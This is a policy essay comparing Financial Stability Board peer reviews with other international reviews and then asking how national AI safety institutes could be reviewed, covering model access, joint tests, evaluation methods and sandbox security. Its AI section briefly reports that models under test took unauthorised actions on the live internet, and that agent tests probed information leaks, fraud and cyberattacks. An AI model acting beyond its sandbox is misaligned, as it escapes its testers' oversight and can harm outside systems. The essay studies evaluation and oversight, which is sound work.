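When the FSB announced the review in June 2025, it said the final report would assess its monitoring tools and make any recommendations needed. In the interim report, the group asked the G20 and the FSB to consider ways to strengthen monitoring and support. It suggested periodically recalculating an index, first published by the FSB in 2021, of how far countries have carried out resolution reforms, but it made no specific proposal for peer reviews. Portfolio's summary of the 2026 report mentions no change to peer reviews either.

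The FSB had apparently started to make changes before then. According to *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms*, its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 ministers in October 2025 that it was strengthening its monitoring and peer review processes. A year later, the FSB rated countries in the review of emergency funding, which may be an example of what he meant.

Publishing the follow-up notes, or at least a table of them, would be a much smaller change. The countries already have to write them.

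### Does adoption show that a review worked?

When a country adopts a reform after a peer review, the review may have had nothing to do with it. The G20 had usually asked for the same reform already. The IMF may have recommended it as well, or a bank may have failed, as in Switzerland.

How the FSB chooses countries makes the problem worse. Under the Handbook, it may review a country because a major reform is coming up that could benefit from feedback. Suppose a finance ministry is already drafting a law on failing banks. The FSB reviews the country and recommends such a law, and parliament passes it a year later. The follow-up note would list the recommendation as carried out, although the law might have been identical without the review. The country also helps choose the topic, so a ministry that wants a good record has a reason to suggest a reform it already planned.

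Other features of the process could make reviews look less useful than they are. The standards committee gives priority to areas where countries are behind, often because the reform is difficult, so progress is likely to be slow after a review even if the review helped. A country may also fix a problem when it hears that reviewers are coming. The reviewers would then praise the fix as a recent accomplishment and make no recommendation, so anyone counting recommendations would miss what may have been the review's biggest effect.

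Comparing reforms doesn't show whether peer review works, because some reforms are harder to carry out than others. According to the interim report, 12 country reviews and three thematic ones had covered resolution by October 2025, but important gaps remained. Seven country reviews and two thematic ones had covered derivatives, where the reforms are largely complete. The interim report mentions no FSB peer review of the move away from LIBOR, a set of interest rate benchmarks that regulators wanted to replace after suspected manipulation, and members have fully carried out that reform. Of these three reforms, those with fewer recorded reviews have therefore progressed further. But resolution reform requires complicated laws and possibly public money, while firms had little choice about leaving LIBOR once the benchmark was due to end.

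Even a reform that a review did cause might not make the financial system safer. By 2020, the main countries for money market funds had broadly adopted the 2012 recommendations, but parts of the new rules could encourage investors to rush to withdraw their money, and the FSB had to revise its advice. Many countries also adopted requirements based on earlier recommendations for open-ended funds, which let investors withdraw their money at short notice, but the FSB later found that the design of the funds hadn't changed much.

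Better evidence would be a country acting soon after a review on a recommendation that neither the IMF nor its own regulator had made. The review would then be the most likely cause. Such cases may be uncommon, because country reviews often follow up on IMF and World Bank recommendations. The Swiss recommendation on auditors would not qualify, since FINMA had identified that problem before the FSB did. Internal government documents could also help if they showed officials citing a review to win an argument with their finance ministry.

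The FSB reviews countries years apart, so researchers could also check whether a country adopts a reform sooner after its review than similar countries still waiting for theirs. The comparison would be rough, with only 25 jurisdictions and so many different topics. It would need a record of what each country did and when, and the follow-up notes are the most obvious place to find one.

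## What makes governments act on a peer review?

Even without the follow-up notes, we can work out how a review might change a government's behaviour and what evidence such a change would leave.

### How could a review without legal force change anything?

There are five plausible ways: pressure from other officials, public criticism, market reaction, use by domestic reformers, and learning. Several could operate at once.

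Peer pressure works on people who know each other. A deputy governor who sits on the same committees year after year may not want to keep explaining why her country hasn't acted. If this drives reform, we would expect countries to change their rules during a review or soon after it, even when no newspaper mentions the report, and to respond to private letters too.

Public criticism only works if people in the country hear about it. The FSB seems to want them to, since its Handbook suggests press conferences, speeches and public events on the findings, and encourages national authorities to publicise the reports. If criticism works, we would expect press coverage first, then questions in parliament, and only then action. We would also expect governments to respond more to findings that are easy to quote.

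Investors could punish a country for a poor review by charging its banks more to borrow. The evidence would be a jump in funding costs on the day of publication, mainly in countries that did worse than investors expected. But a review moves prices only if it contains new information, and most FSB findings rest on laws that bank analysts can already read. A market reaction is more likely if rules require banks or investors to treat a badly rated country differently.

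Domestic reformers can use a peer review to help win support for changes they already wanted. A regulator that wants the power to fine banks, for example, can tell the finance ministry that foreign experts recommend it too. Evidence of this would be officials citing the review in the papers that accompany a bill. If reviews work this way, reform would also depend on whether anyone inside the country already wanted it, so the same recommendation might succeed in one country and fail in another.

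Officials may act without any pressure because they learn that another country has a better method. In the Handbook, the FSB calls sharing experience a key benefit of its reviews and says country reports should identify lessons for others. If officials are learning, some changes should appear in countries that nobody criticised, including the reviewers' own. For example, the Australian officials who reviewed the Netherlands might copy the Dutch way of sharing intelligence on cyber threats.

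These explanations imply different review designs. Officials can learn from each other in private, where they may speak more freely, but public criticism and market reactions require a published, preferably blunt, report.

### What does research say about peer pressure?

Political scientists have tried to measure this pressure directly. In the conference paper *Fears of the Peers?*, Carraro, Conzelmann and colleagues asked how reviews among states acquire authority. In the journal version, announced in FASoS Research's *Open access article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'*, they compared five peer reviews by surveying and interviewing participants.

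Participants felt both peer and public pressure, but the amount varied a lot between reviews. To explain the difference, the researchers put weight on how the review was set up and on whether participants accepted pressure as a legitimate part of it. The policy area, the international organisation in charge and the reviewers' expertise did not explain it.

This suggests that design matters, and that we can't assume the FSB's reviews influence governments just because another financial body's do. But the study measured how much pressure people felt, not whether their governments acted. Officials who have spent months on a review also have a reason to believe that it mattered.

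The source of the criticism also seems to matter. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, governments examine each other's human rights records, and the reviewed state must say publicly whether it accepts each recommendation. The state can dismiss criticism from an enemy as a smear, but ignoring the same criticism from a strategic partner could damage a relationship it values.

The FSB has no equivalent rule that a country must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. Such a rule would take little effort to follow and would give outsiders a public record to check later. The finding about partners also makes it hard to choose reviewers, because a country's close partners are probably both the reviewers it would take most seriously and the ones most reluctant to criticise it.

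### Can non-binding financial rules have force?

Chris Brummer, a law professor, argued in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* (2012) that the lack of a treaty behind agreed financial standards matters less than it seems, because governments can face other penalties for ignoring them. They may lose the trust of other regulators, their banks may face higher costs, and international bodies can make access or membership more difficult.

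Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more sceptical in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). National regulators answer to politicians and face pressure from industries at home, so they cooperate readily when everyone gains, but much less readily when a standard would make their own banks lose business. Networks of regulators have few ways to make a member keep a promise that goes against its interests.

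Eric Helleiner raised similar doubts about the FSB itself in *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014). American officials had presented the new board as a pillar of the world economy alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Helleiner thought this greatly exaggerated what a body with a small staff and no formal power could do.

Brummer and Verdier disagree less than they appear to, because Brummer's argument depends on someone penalizing governments that ignore a review, while Verdier's applies best when no one does. For any particular review, it is therefore useful to ask who would penalize a government for ignoring it, and how severely.

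Sceptics also object that governments may adopt a rule on paper and then not enforce it. Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" in *Governing Finance* (2008), a book about East Asian countries that adopted international standards after the 1997 crisis. The FSB's teams mostly lack the access they would need to check enforcement.

Shaming can also backfire. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that it often produces anger, denial and resistance, especially when cultural outsiders seem to be condemning local practices. The danger is probably smaller in financial regulation, where the critics belong to the same profession and the subject is rarely part of anyone's national identity. In climate policy, criticism by international campaign groups between 1990 and 2020 seems to have pushed governments towards climate laws, particularly governments that depended on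 trade and had already committed to global climate norms. FSB members mostly fit that description, since they trade heavily and have signed up to the standards. But campaign groups can criticise governments more bluntly than an FSB report can.

Reviews by four other bodies help show which of these arguments holds in practice. Each differs from the FSB's in an important way. The Basel Committee gives grades, the Financial Action Task Force publishes a list of deficient countries, the European Securities and Markets Authority once examined a single case in detail, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends a second team to check what has changed.

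### Did a bad grade change the EU's bank rules?

The Basel Committee compares each member's bank rules with its own standards. In 2014 it published its assessment of the European Union, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations*. A Canadian supervisor led the team, which had six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States, and none from the EU.

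The work took about 15 months, from the first meeting in September 2013 to publication in December 2014. The EU filled in a questionnaire about its own rules, and the team compared those rules with the Basel text clause by clause. The team also met banks in Britain, France and Germany. A separate review team checked the report before the Committee approved it.

The assessors had better evidence about rules than about banks. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, gave them only summary statistics on the 20 banks in the sample, to protect the banks' identities. The assessors accepted the quality of these statistics in good faith. They did not examine how well supervisors enforced the rules or whether banks followed them.

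The assessment was stricter than an FSB review in one respect, because the EU had to prove that a deviation was too small to matter. Rules tougher than the Basel minimum also did not offset weaker rules unless both dealt with the same problem.

Of the 14 parts of the EU's rules that the team graded, eight were compliant and four largely compliant. The rules that let banks use their own models to measure credit risk were materially non-compliant. The team gave the lowest grade, non-compliant, to the rules on counterparty credit risk, which is the risk that the other side of a derivative contract fails to pay. The EU's overall grade was materially non-compliant.

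The lowest grade was mainly due to one exemption. When a bank's derivative counterparty becomes less creditworthy, the contract loses value even if the counterparty never defaults. Banks call this credit valuation adjustment (CVA) risk, and Basel III requires them to hold capital against it. The EU had exempted contracts with many counterparties, including non-financial companies, which wanted to keep hedging costs down.

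The EU thanked the assessors for their rigour but declined to promise a change in the law on CVA. It argued that new legislation was hard to justify when the Committee was about to revise its own CVA standard. That was a reasonable excuse in 2014, but it is less convincing now. *Staying alive*, an article on Risk.net, found the exemption still in place almost four years after the Committee had condemned it, even though the EBA had long opposed it. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA issues follow-up peer review report on the exclusion from the CVA* (2025) reported that in November 2025, nearly eleven years after the grade, EU authorities were still checking how supervisors dealt with one part of the exemption, the contracts with companies outside the EU.

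The exemption stayed in place despite the lowest available grade and opposition from a powerful domestic critic. This illustrates Verdier's point, because European companies and banks gained from the rule and no foreign regulator imposed a penalty big enough to outweigh that gain. Market participants had little reason to impose one either, because according to the EU every bank in the sample would still have been well capitalised after correcting for the differences.

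The grades may have had more effect elsewhere. The Committee had published a preliminary assessment in October 2012, when the EU's rules were still a draft. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* described the report as unusually blunt and said it touched on a sensitive subject in Europe. According to the article, the report found the draft materially non-compliant in its treatment of risky exposures, such as low-rated government debt, and in the quality of the capital that banks could count as a buffer. By 2014 the EU's grade for its definition of capital had risen to largely compliant.

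That looks like progress, and the timing makes sense, since legislators can amend a draft more easily than a law. But the Committee had improved its method between the two reports, which could explain part of the difference. According to the 2014 report, the EU also dealt with several of the team's initial findings during the review. Peer pressure should produce early fixes like these, though many of them probably closed technical gaps that nobody in Europe wanted to defend.

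The EU listed only one further issue that it intended to address, the permission for banks to permanently exclude some exposures from their own risk models. Even on this issue, the authorities wrote only that they "intend to seek to significantly limit" the permission's use.

Countries sometimes influenced the standard they were graded against, so a low grade did not always mean that a country was behind. The assessors criticised the EU for rules that split a mortgage into a safer part and a riskier part with different capital requirements. The EU replied that the Basel text did not clearly forbid this. In 2017 the Committee revised its standard and gave countries the option of splitting loans in a similar way.

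Outsiders also used the grade. *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that closer compliance was in the EU's own long-term interest. It called for the European Central Bank to act in the short term and for legislators to change the law later. The title shows how useful a grade is to campaigners, but it was slightly unfair, because the United States was graded only "largely compliant" in a report published at the same time as the EU's.

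Follow-up was fairly weak. According to the Basel Committee, the EU reported its own progress each March from 2016 to 2019. Outside experts have since assessed other EU rules, such as those on bank liquidity, but not the capital rules. The Committee has apparently scheduled the next assessment of the capital rules for the second quarter of 2029, more than 14 years after the last one.

Meanwhile the EU has found new reasons to wait. In 2025 the IMF was still recommending that the euro area implement Basel III in full. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) adopted temporary relief from the new rules on market risk, saying that European banks had to compete on equal terms and it needed time to see what other major jurisdictions would do. At the end of September 2026 the market risk standard was in force in only a little over 40% of the Basel Committee's member jurisdictions. Other countries'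 delays gave the EU an excuse, just as they had given one to FSB members that were slow to adopt the rules on minimum haircuts.

The EBA also grades its own members, with similarly mixed results. After a 2023 peer review of how national supervisors handle CVA risk, the EBA (2025) followed up with the same authorities. All had made some progress on assessing the risk. But only Hungary's had made a specific effort to check compliance with the technical standard on excluded contracts, and only Hungary's grade rose, from "largely applied" to "fully applied". Unlike the FSB, which doesn't publish its notes, the EBA reported which authorities had improved.

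### Why do countries fear the Financial Action Task Force?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Like the FSB, it can't make law, but finance ministers will fly to Paris to argue about a FATF peer review, even if they have never read one by the FSB.

Officials from other countries, including bank supervisors, prosecutors and police, carry out the FATF's "mutual evaluations" with help from its secretariat. They spend around two weeks in the country under review and talk to banks and other firms as well as the authorities. They give two sets of grades, one for whether the laws meet the FATF's 40 recommendations and one for whether the system works in practice. A country can pass the first and fail the second, which makes mock compliance harder to hide.

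Most countries then report on their progress to the FATF or its regional partners. Those with the worst results enter an observation period, and if they don't improve enough they may join the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. A listed country agrees to an action plan, the FATF publishes updates three times a year, and a team visits before the country comes off the list. The FATF also asks its members to take protective measures against countries on a much shorter "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea.

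The FATF's grey list works mainly through banks. Their compliance departments treat a country's listing as a sign of risk, ask more questions about payments and sometimes drop customers. Thousands of firms take these steps to protect themselves, so the FATF doesn't have to punish anyone itself.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They estimated that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country was gray-listed. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments between banks, but the number they sent did not change.

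These effects are large, and 7.6% of GDP is almost suspiciously so. The FATF doesn't choose countries at random. A government that can't control money laundering may also have a weak currency, a corruption scandal or a political crisis, and any of these could drive investors away in the same year. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select which other influences to control for, but it can't control for anything missing from the data. Their estimate also had a wide margin of error. It could even be too low, since investors who expect a listing may leave before it happens.

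Neither study shows that the same would happen to a rich country. The FATF has never put a G7 member on the grey list, so there is no evidence on whether banks would then treat London or New York as suspect.

There is better evidence that the threat of listing speeds up legislation. South Africa received a poor evaluation in 2021. Its parliament amended several laws in December 2022, weeks before the FATF was due to decide whether to list the country. The FATF listed it anyway in February 2023, and removed it in October 2025 after the government completed its action plan. South Africa had its own reasons to fight corruption, but the deadline explains the timing of the vote much better.

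More laws don't necessarily mean less money laundering. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many of those countries still used them poorly. The FATF's list is evidently better at getting laws passed than at producing investigations and convictions.

### What did a close look at Wirecard achieve?

Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion on its balance sheet probably did not exist, and it collapsed within days. The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's securities regulators, to examine how the German authorities had supervised the company's accounts. ESMA staff and experts from national regulators carried out the review, and ESMA published the report on 3 November 2020.

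The review differed from an FSB country review mostly in its subject, which was how two bodies had dealt with one company, Wirecard. The bodies were BaFin, the German financial regulator, and a private panel that checked listed companies' accounts. The team judged them against EU guidelines on enforcing financial reporting and looked at the scope and timing of the panel's examinations of Wirecard, which it could not have assessed by reading the law alone.

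ESMA found that the panel had been too slow and not sceptical enough, and that its examinations hadn't adequately addressed journalists' and whistleblowers' allegations. It also found that BaFin and the panel misunderstood each other's roles. BaFin had too little information about which of its employees held shares in the companies it supervised, and it reported to the finance ministry so often, sometimes before taking action, that ESMA saw a risk of political influence.

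Large changes followed. In January 2021 the finance ministry announced that BaFin's president would leave. Later that year parliament passed a law to strengthen financial oversight, and from 2022 BaFin took over the panel's work.

But ESMA deserves little of the credit. In June 2020, before the review had properly started, the German government decided to end its contract with the panel. The finance ministry circulated a draft of the new law in October, before ESMA published its review. A parliamentary inquiry was also under way, and newspapers had been covering the scandal for months. Events followed much the same sequence in Switzerland after Credit Suisse failed.

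Access to the details of a case clearly improved ESMA's diagnosis. It is much harder to tell whether that access made Germany act faster, because a scandal of that size would have forced a government to act even without ESMA's report. It also helped ESMA that the company was already bankrupt. A regulator has less reason to protect the secrets of a firm that no longer exists, and a government looking for someone to blame is unusually willing to have its regulator criticised.

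### Does a return visit help?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, in which foreign nuclear regulators review a country's own regulator at that country's invitation. The country first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards, and the reviewers then visit for around two weeks. They interview staff and usually accompany inspectors to a nuclear site to watch them work, while the FSB's Handbook provides for nothing similar.

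The team makes recommendations where the regulator falls short of the standards and suggestions where it could simply do better, but it gives no grades. Some years later the country should invite a follow-up mission, which reports which findings the regulator has dealt with. A government that plans to do nothing knows that this mission will record its inaction.

Japan has experienced both the weakness and the usefulness of this process. An IAEA team visited in 2007, when the nuclear safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team examined the regulator's independence but accepted the official view that it was effectively independent, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. Japan replaced the regulator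 in 2012.

The IAEA reviewed the new regulator in January 2016 and criticised its rigid inspection rules. It wanted the law changed to give inspectors more freedom. Parliament amended the law in 2017 to address the criticism, an IAEA team returned in January 2020 to check progress, and the new inspection system started that April. This is close to what one would hope to see from a review. Still, the regulator was only a few years old and wanted better inspections itself, so the IAEA may have been helping a reform that was already likely to succeed.

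Reviews held by invitation produce a biased sample, because regulators are more likely to ask for one when they expect to do well or want support for a change. A country can also delay the follow-up if it has no progress to report. EU law reduces this problem by requiring member states to invite a peer review of their nuclear regulation at least every ten years.

### Which features go with change?

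The table compares the FSB's reviews with the other four.

| Review | Who reviews | What they see | Do they grade? | What follows | Change observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB peer reviews | a small team of members' officials, with the Secretariat | written answers, documents, a brief visit | not under the Handbook, but the 2026 thematic review did | an unpublished progress note; possibly a letter or published concerns | some reforms, rarely traceable to a review |
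| Basel Committee, EU capital rules | experts from other member jurisdictions | rules in detail, bank data only in summary | yes, for each part and overall | the country reports on itself; no new assessment of the capital rules for over a decade | early fixes to the rules; the CVA exemption survived |
| FATF mutual evaluations | officials from other countries, with the secretariat | laws, results in practice, interviews with firms | yes, for laws and for results | action plans, repeated checks and a public list | new laws, often quickly; weaker results in practice |
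| ESMA, Wirecard | ESMA staff and national experts | how two bodies handled one company | findings against guidelines, no overall mark | published recommendations | a major overhaul, which had already begun |
| IAEA reviews of nuclear regulators | foreign regulators, with IAEA staff | self-assessment, interviews, inspectors at work | no | a follow-up mission | in Japan, a new inspection law after the 2016 review |

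The strongest pattern is that governments act on a review when someone other than the reviewers will punish them for inaction. Banks play this role for the FATF. Voters and journalists played it in Germany, though they were reacting more to the Wirecard fraud than to ESMA's report. Nobody put similar pressure on the EU over its CVA exemption, which is still in place.

Grades seem useful mainly to whoever is applying the pressure. The EU disregarded the lowest grade available, while Japan changed its law after a review that gave no grades. Governments fear the FATF's grades because poor ones can put a country on its list. An FSB rating of "non-compliant" has had no such consequence so far, although the press clearly likes to report it.

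Follow-up reviews appear to be useful and relatively inexpensive. The IAEA and the FATF both conduct them in person, and both can point to reforms that followed their criticism. The EBA's follow-up review of CVA supervision found at least some progress everywhere. A regulator could easily adopt this practice without threatening anyone.

Better access improved what reviewers found, at least in the Wirecard case, but there is little evidence that it improves how governments respond. A government may find a detailed and accurate report harder to dismiss, but it can still ignore it.

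Four cases can't establish any of this. Each was chosen for an unusual feature and a well-documented result, so they are little guide to ordinary, little-noticed reviews. The FATF combines grades, site visits, deadlines and a public list, and its record alone can't show which of them makes governments act. Nuclear safety, money laundering and bank capital also differ in how much reform costs and who resists it. The most dramatic changes came after a scandal or an accident, when reform was likely anyway.

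A better test would be an organisation that changes one feature of its reviews and keeps the rest. The FSB has more or less done this with emergency funding for failing banks. It found gaps in 2016 and 2019 without rating any country, and has now rated countries on the same subject. If the badly rated countries close those gaps much faster than they did after the earlier reviews, the ratings will explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because the bank failures of 2023 have also given governments a reason to act.

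## What could be reviewed in a national AI safety institute?

The jobs of bank and nuclear supervisors have changed little in decades, so their reviewers know roughly what to expect. AI safety institutes are only a few years old, so a reviewer would first have to find out what each one is for and what its government lets it do.

Some have dropped the word "safety" from their names. The main ones in late 2026 are:

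| Jurisdiction | Body | Where it sits | How it gets unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | the science and technology department | by agreement with developers |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | by agreement |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | a government agency for information technology | by agreement |
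| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | a university research centre | by agreement |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | a state research institute for electronics | by agreement; powers to investigate companies belong to the science ministry |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | the industry department | by agreement |
| European Union | AI Office | the European Commission | the Commission can require access |

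Their jobs differ too. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, briefs policymakers, and carries out and funds research on making AI safer. The American centre runs automated tests of coding, reasoning and mathematics, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), and coordinates the government's testing for capabilities that could help in cyber, chemical or biological attacks. The US Commerce Department renamed the centre in June 2025 and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so the centre might not welcome foreign reviewers.

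A fair review couldn't expect the same amount of testing from every institute, because their budgets differ so much. The UK institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It had tested over 30 advanced models by March 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised it another £120 million in October. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million for five years, less than the UK institute gets in one. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. The Canadian and American figures date from the institutes' launch and may be out of date.

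### Who can insist on seeing a model?

Most national AI safety institutes can't require access to models. A House of Commons committee found that the UK institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as one of ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

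An institute's access to models can also depend on a foreign government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting new frontier models. By 12 October 2026 the UK institute was testing them again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government said this followed work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A reviewer who faulted the institute for missing a model during the ban would have been blaming it for a US government decision.

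The European Commission is the exception. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model, which can include its source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

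A legal right to access a model is less useful without people who can test it. A cooperative developer may also show an institute more than any law requires. The UK institute says its collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop their models, and such access would be hard to write into a statute.

Britain may soon acquire some powers of its own, but commentators disagree about how broad they would be. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, in *Cyber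 security*, read it as a power to gather information after an incident in which someone lost control of an AI agent, and noted that the minister couldn't immediately give MPs an example. The government is leaving the details to later regulations, so both readings could prove partly right. On Miller's reading, the power would not help the institute test a model before release.

A reviewer could examine an institute's access to models in some detail, even where that access is voluntary. The reviewer could ask how many days before release the institute received a model, whether it was the version later released to the public, and whether testers could switch off its safeguards or read its reasoning. An institute that had two weeks with one company's model and two days with another's should be able to explain what it left out of the shorter test.

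### What does their network do?

The institutes already have an international body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

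The founding statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations". They agreed to cooperate on research, testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and including more countries. Unlike the FSB, they did not make review by other members a condition of membership.

There is no sign that any member has gone through such a review. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists what they had produced: guidance, testing tools and essays on method. Staff may well have looked over each other's work in private, but private checks wouldn't give the public or a parliament anything to act on.

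### What did the joint tests show?

The closest the members have come to checking each other is to test the same models together. They have held at least three joint exercises:

| Exercise | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | academic knowledge, sticking to the facts in a supplied text, several languages |
| early 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | resisting harmful requests in ten languages |
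| July 2025 | models acting as agents, which use tools and take several steps by themselves | leaking sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks |

In the second exercise, the participants found that the models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the automated grading. In the third, they found they had to read the record of an agent's actions, because the final result could hide a failure.

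Readers can learn little from these results about which institute tests well. The members wanted to improve their methods, not to rank one another. In the language exercise, different institutes handled different languages. If Kenya's results in Kiswahili differed from Japan's in Japanese, the reason could be the model, the translation or the graders, and a reader couldn't easily tell which.

Even institutes using identical methods could get different scores. Suppose a model can answer half of a large pool of questions, and two institutes each draw 100 questions from the pool at random. Chance alone could easily put their scores up to 14 percentage points apart, so a reviewer couldn't conclude from a ten-point gap that either institute had made a mistake. To make their scores comparable, the institutes would have to use the same questions and settings, and run each question several times.

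### Are the test methods sound?

A reviewer would have the most material to work from here. In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first common guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests graded by software, often by another AI model.

The members advise evaluators to decide why they are running a test before they run it, and to define exactly what they want to measure. Evaluators should then check that the questions measure it, that the questions aren't too easy or too hard to separate one model from another, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They should also compare the automated marks with human marks on a representative sample. If they adjust their prompts, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

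Most of this is recorded in writing. A visiting team could pick three of an institute's evaluations, ask for the files, and check whether the definition was written before the results came in and whether anyone had checked the scoring. This would be closer to how the IAEA observes nuclear inspectors at work than to an FSB questionnaire, and it needn't take long.

The hardest part to check is "elicitation", the effort to get the best performance out of a model. A model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a better one, or with more time. In a July 2026 research briefing, the UK institute warned that tests with smaller computing budgets may understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute said that readers should always interpret an estimate of cyber risk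 in light of the computing budget behind it, and that the most informative tests may be expensive.

This briefing is a good example of what a reviewer could use. One institute might give an AI agent an hour to break into a test network and report that it failed. A second might give the same agent ten hours and report that it got in. Both reports would be true, but only the second would alarm a minister. A reviewer could ask the first institute whether the agent was still making progress when the hour ended, and whether the institute stopped the test for a scientific reason or because the money had run out.

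### Are the institute's own tests secure?

In August 2026 the UK institute reported that models it was testing had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, so an institute that wants companies to contain their models should be able to show that it contains the ones it tests.

A reviewer could examine how the institute isolates a model from outside systems, who watches it during a test and who can stop it. The reviewer would probably learn the most from the log of incidents and near misses, and from how long the institute took to tell anyone affected. A reviewer could also check how the institute protects what companies share with it, such as unreleased models and details of their safeguards, because a leak could lead companies to end voluntary access immediately.

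The shared guidance doesn't help with most of this. It excludes tests of agents, including how to set up the "sandbox", the closed environment that should keep an agent away from real systems, and refers evaluators to other documents. The network plans to focus its next guidance on agents, and the British government said in October 2026 that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre on containing incidents that involve agents.

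Foreign reviewers would themselves be a security risk. An institute's questions about biological weapons are sensitive, and if they leak, they may end up in the training data of future models, which would make the test worthless. An institute could show reviewers only its procedures and a few harmless sample questions, but then it would be choosing the evidence it is judged on, as bank supervisors can in an FSB review.

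### Does the institute depend on the companies it tests?

If companies can withdraw an institute's access whenever they like, the institute has some reason not to annoy them, even if no company ever makes a threat.

The UK institute has other ties to AI companies. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, the institute's flagship programme of research on keeping AI under control, and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and its staff include senior former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind.

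None of this proves that the institute is lenient with anyone. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned by building them, and money for outside research is different from money for the testing team. But a reviewer could ask for a register of staff members' shares in AI companies, the rules on moving to and from those companies, and any case in which a developer asked for changes to a report. Reviewers can find gaps in such records, as ESMA's Wirecard review did in BaFin's records of its employees' shares.

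Independence from ministers is a separate problem. The UK institute is part of a government department whose purpose includes backing British business and spreading new technology. The institute's website has listed Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. These ties give the institute more influence than most technical bodies have, but they also make it harder to tell scientific advice from government policy.

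The Commons committee proposed a new regulator, separate from the institute, with powers to pause risky training and delay or prohibit deployment. The institute would keep to technical evidence. So far the government has promised much less. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying that the plans the government announced on 12 October contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government tabled its amendment a week later.

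### What does the institute publish?

The network's members agree on the broad principles. In the AI Security Institute's February 2026 summary, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they said that evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work. Reports should describe each test separately, state how uncertain the results are, and give the main findings in language policymakers can follow.

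They hadn't agreed on what to keep secret. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as test data on biological and cyber threats and ways to get around a model's safeguards. These exceptions are sensible, but they cover the most important tests for dangerous capabilities and give an institute an easy excuse to withhold an embarrassing result.

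A reviewer with the right clearance could compare an institute's full reports with the published ones. If the institute has tested 30 models and published detailed results on ten, the reviewer should also ask why it hasn't done so for the other 20. Those results might be unremarkable, or the developers might have objected.

### Who declares that a dangerous capability has arrived?

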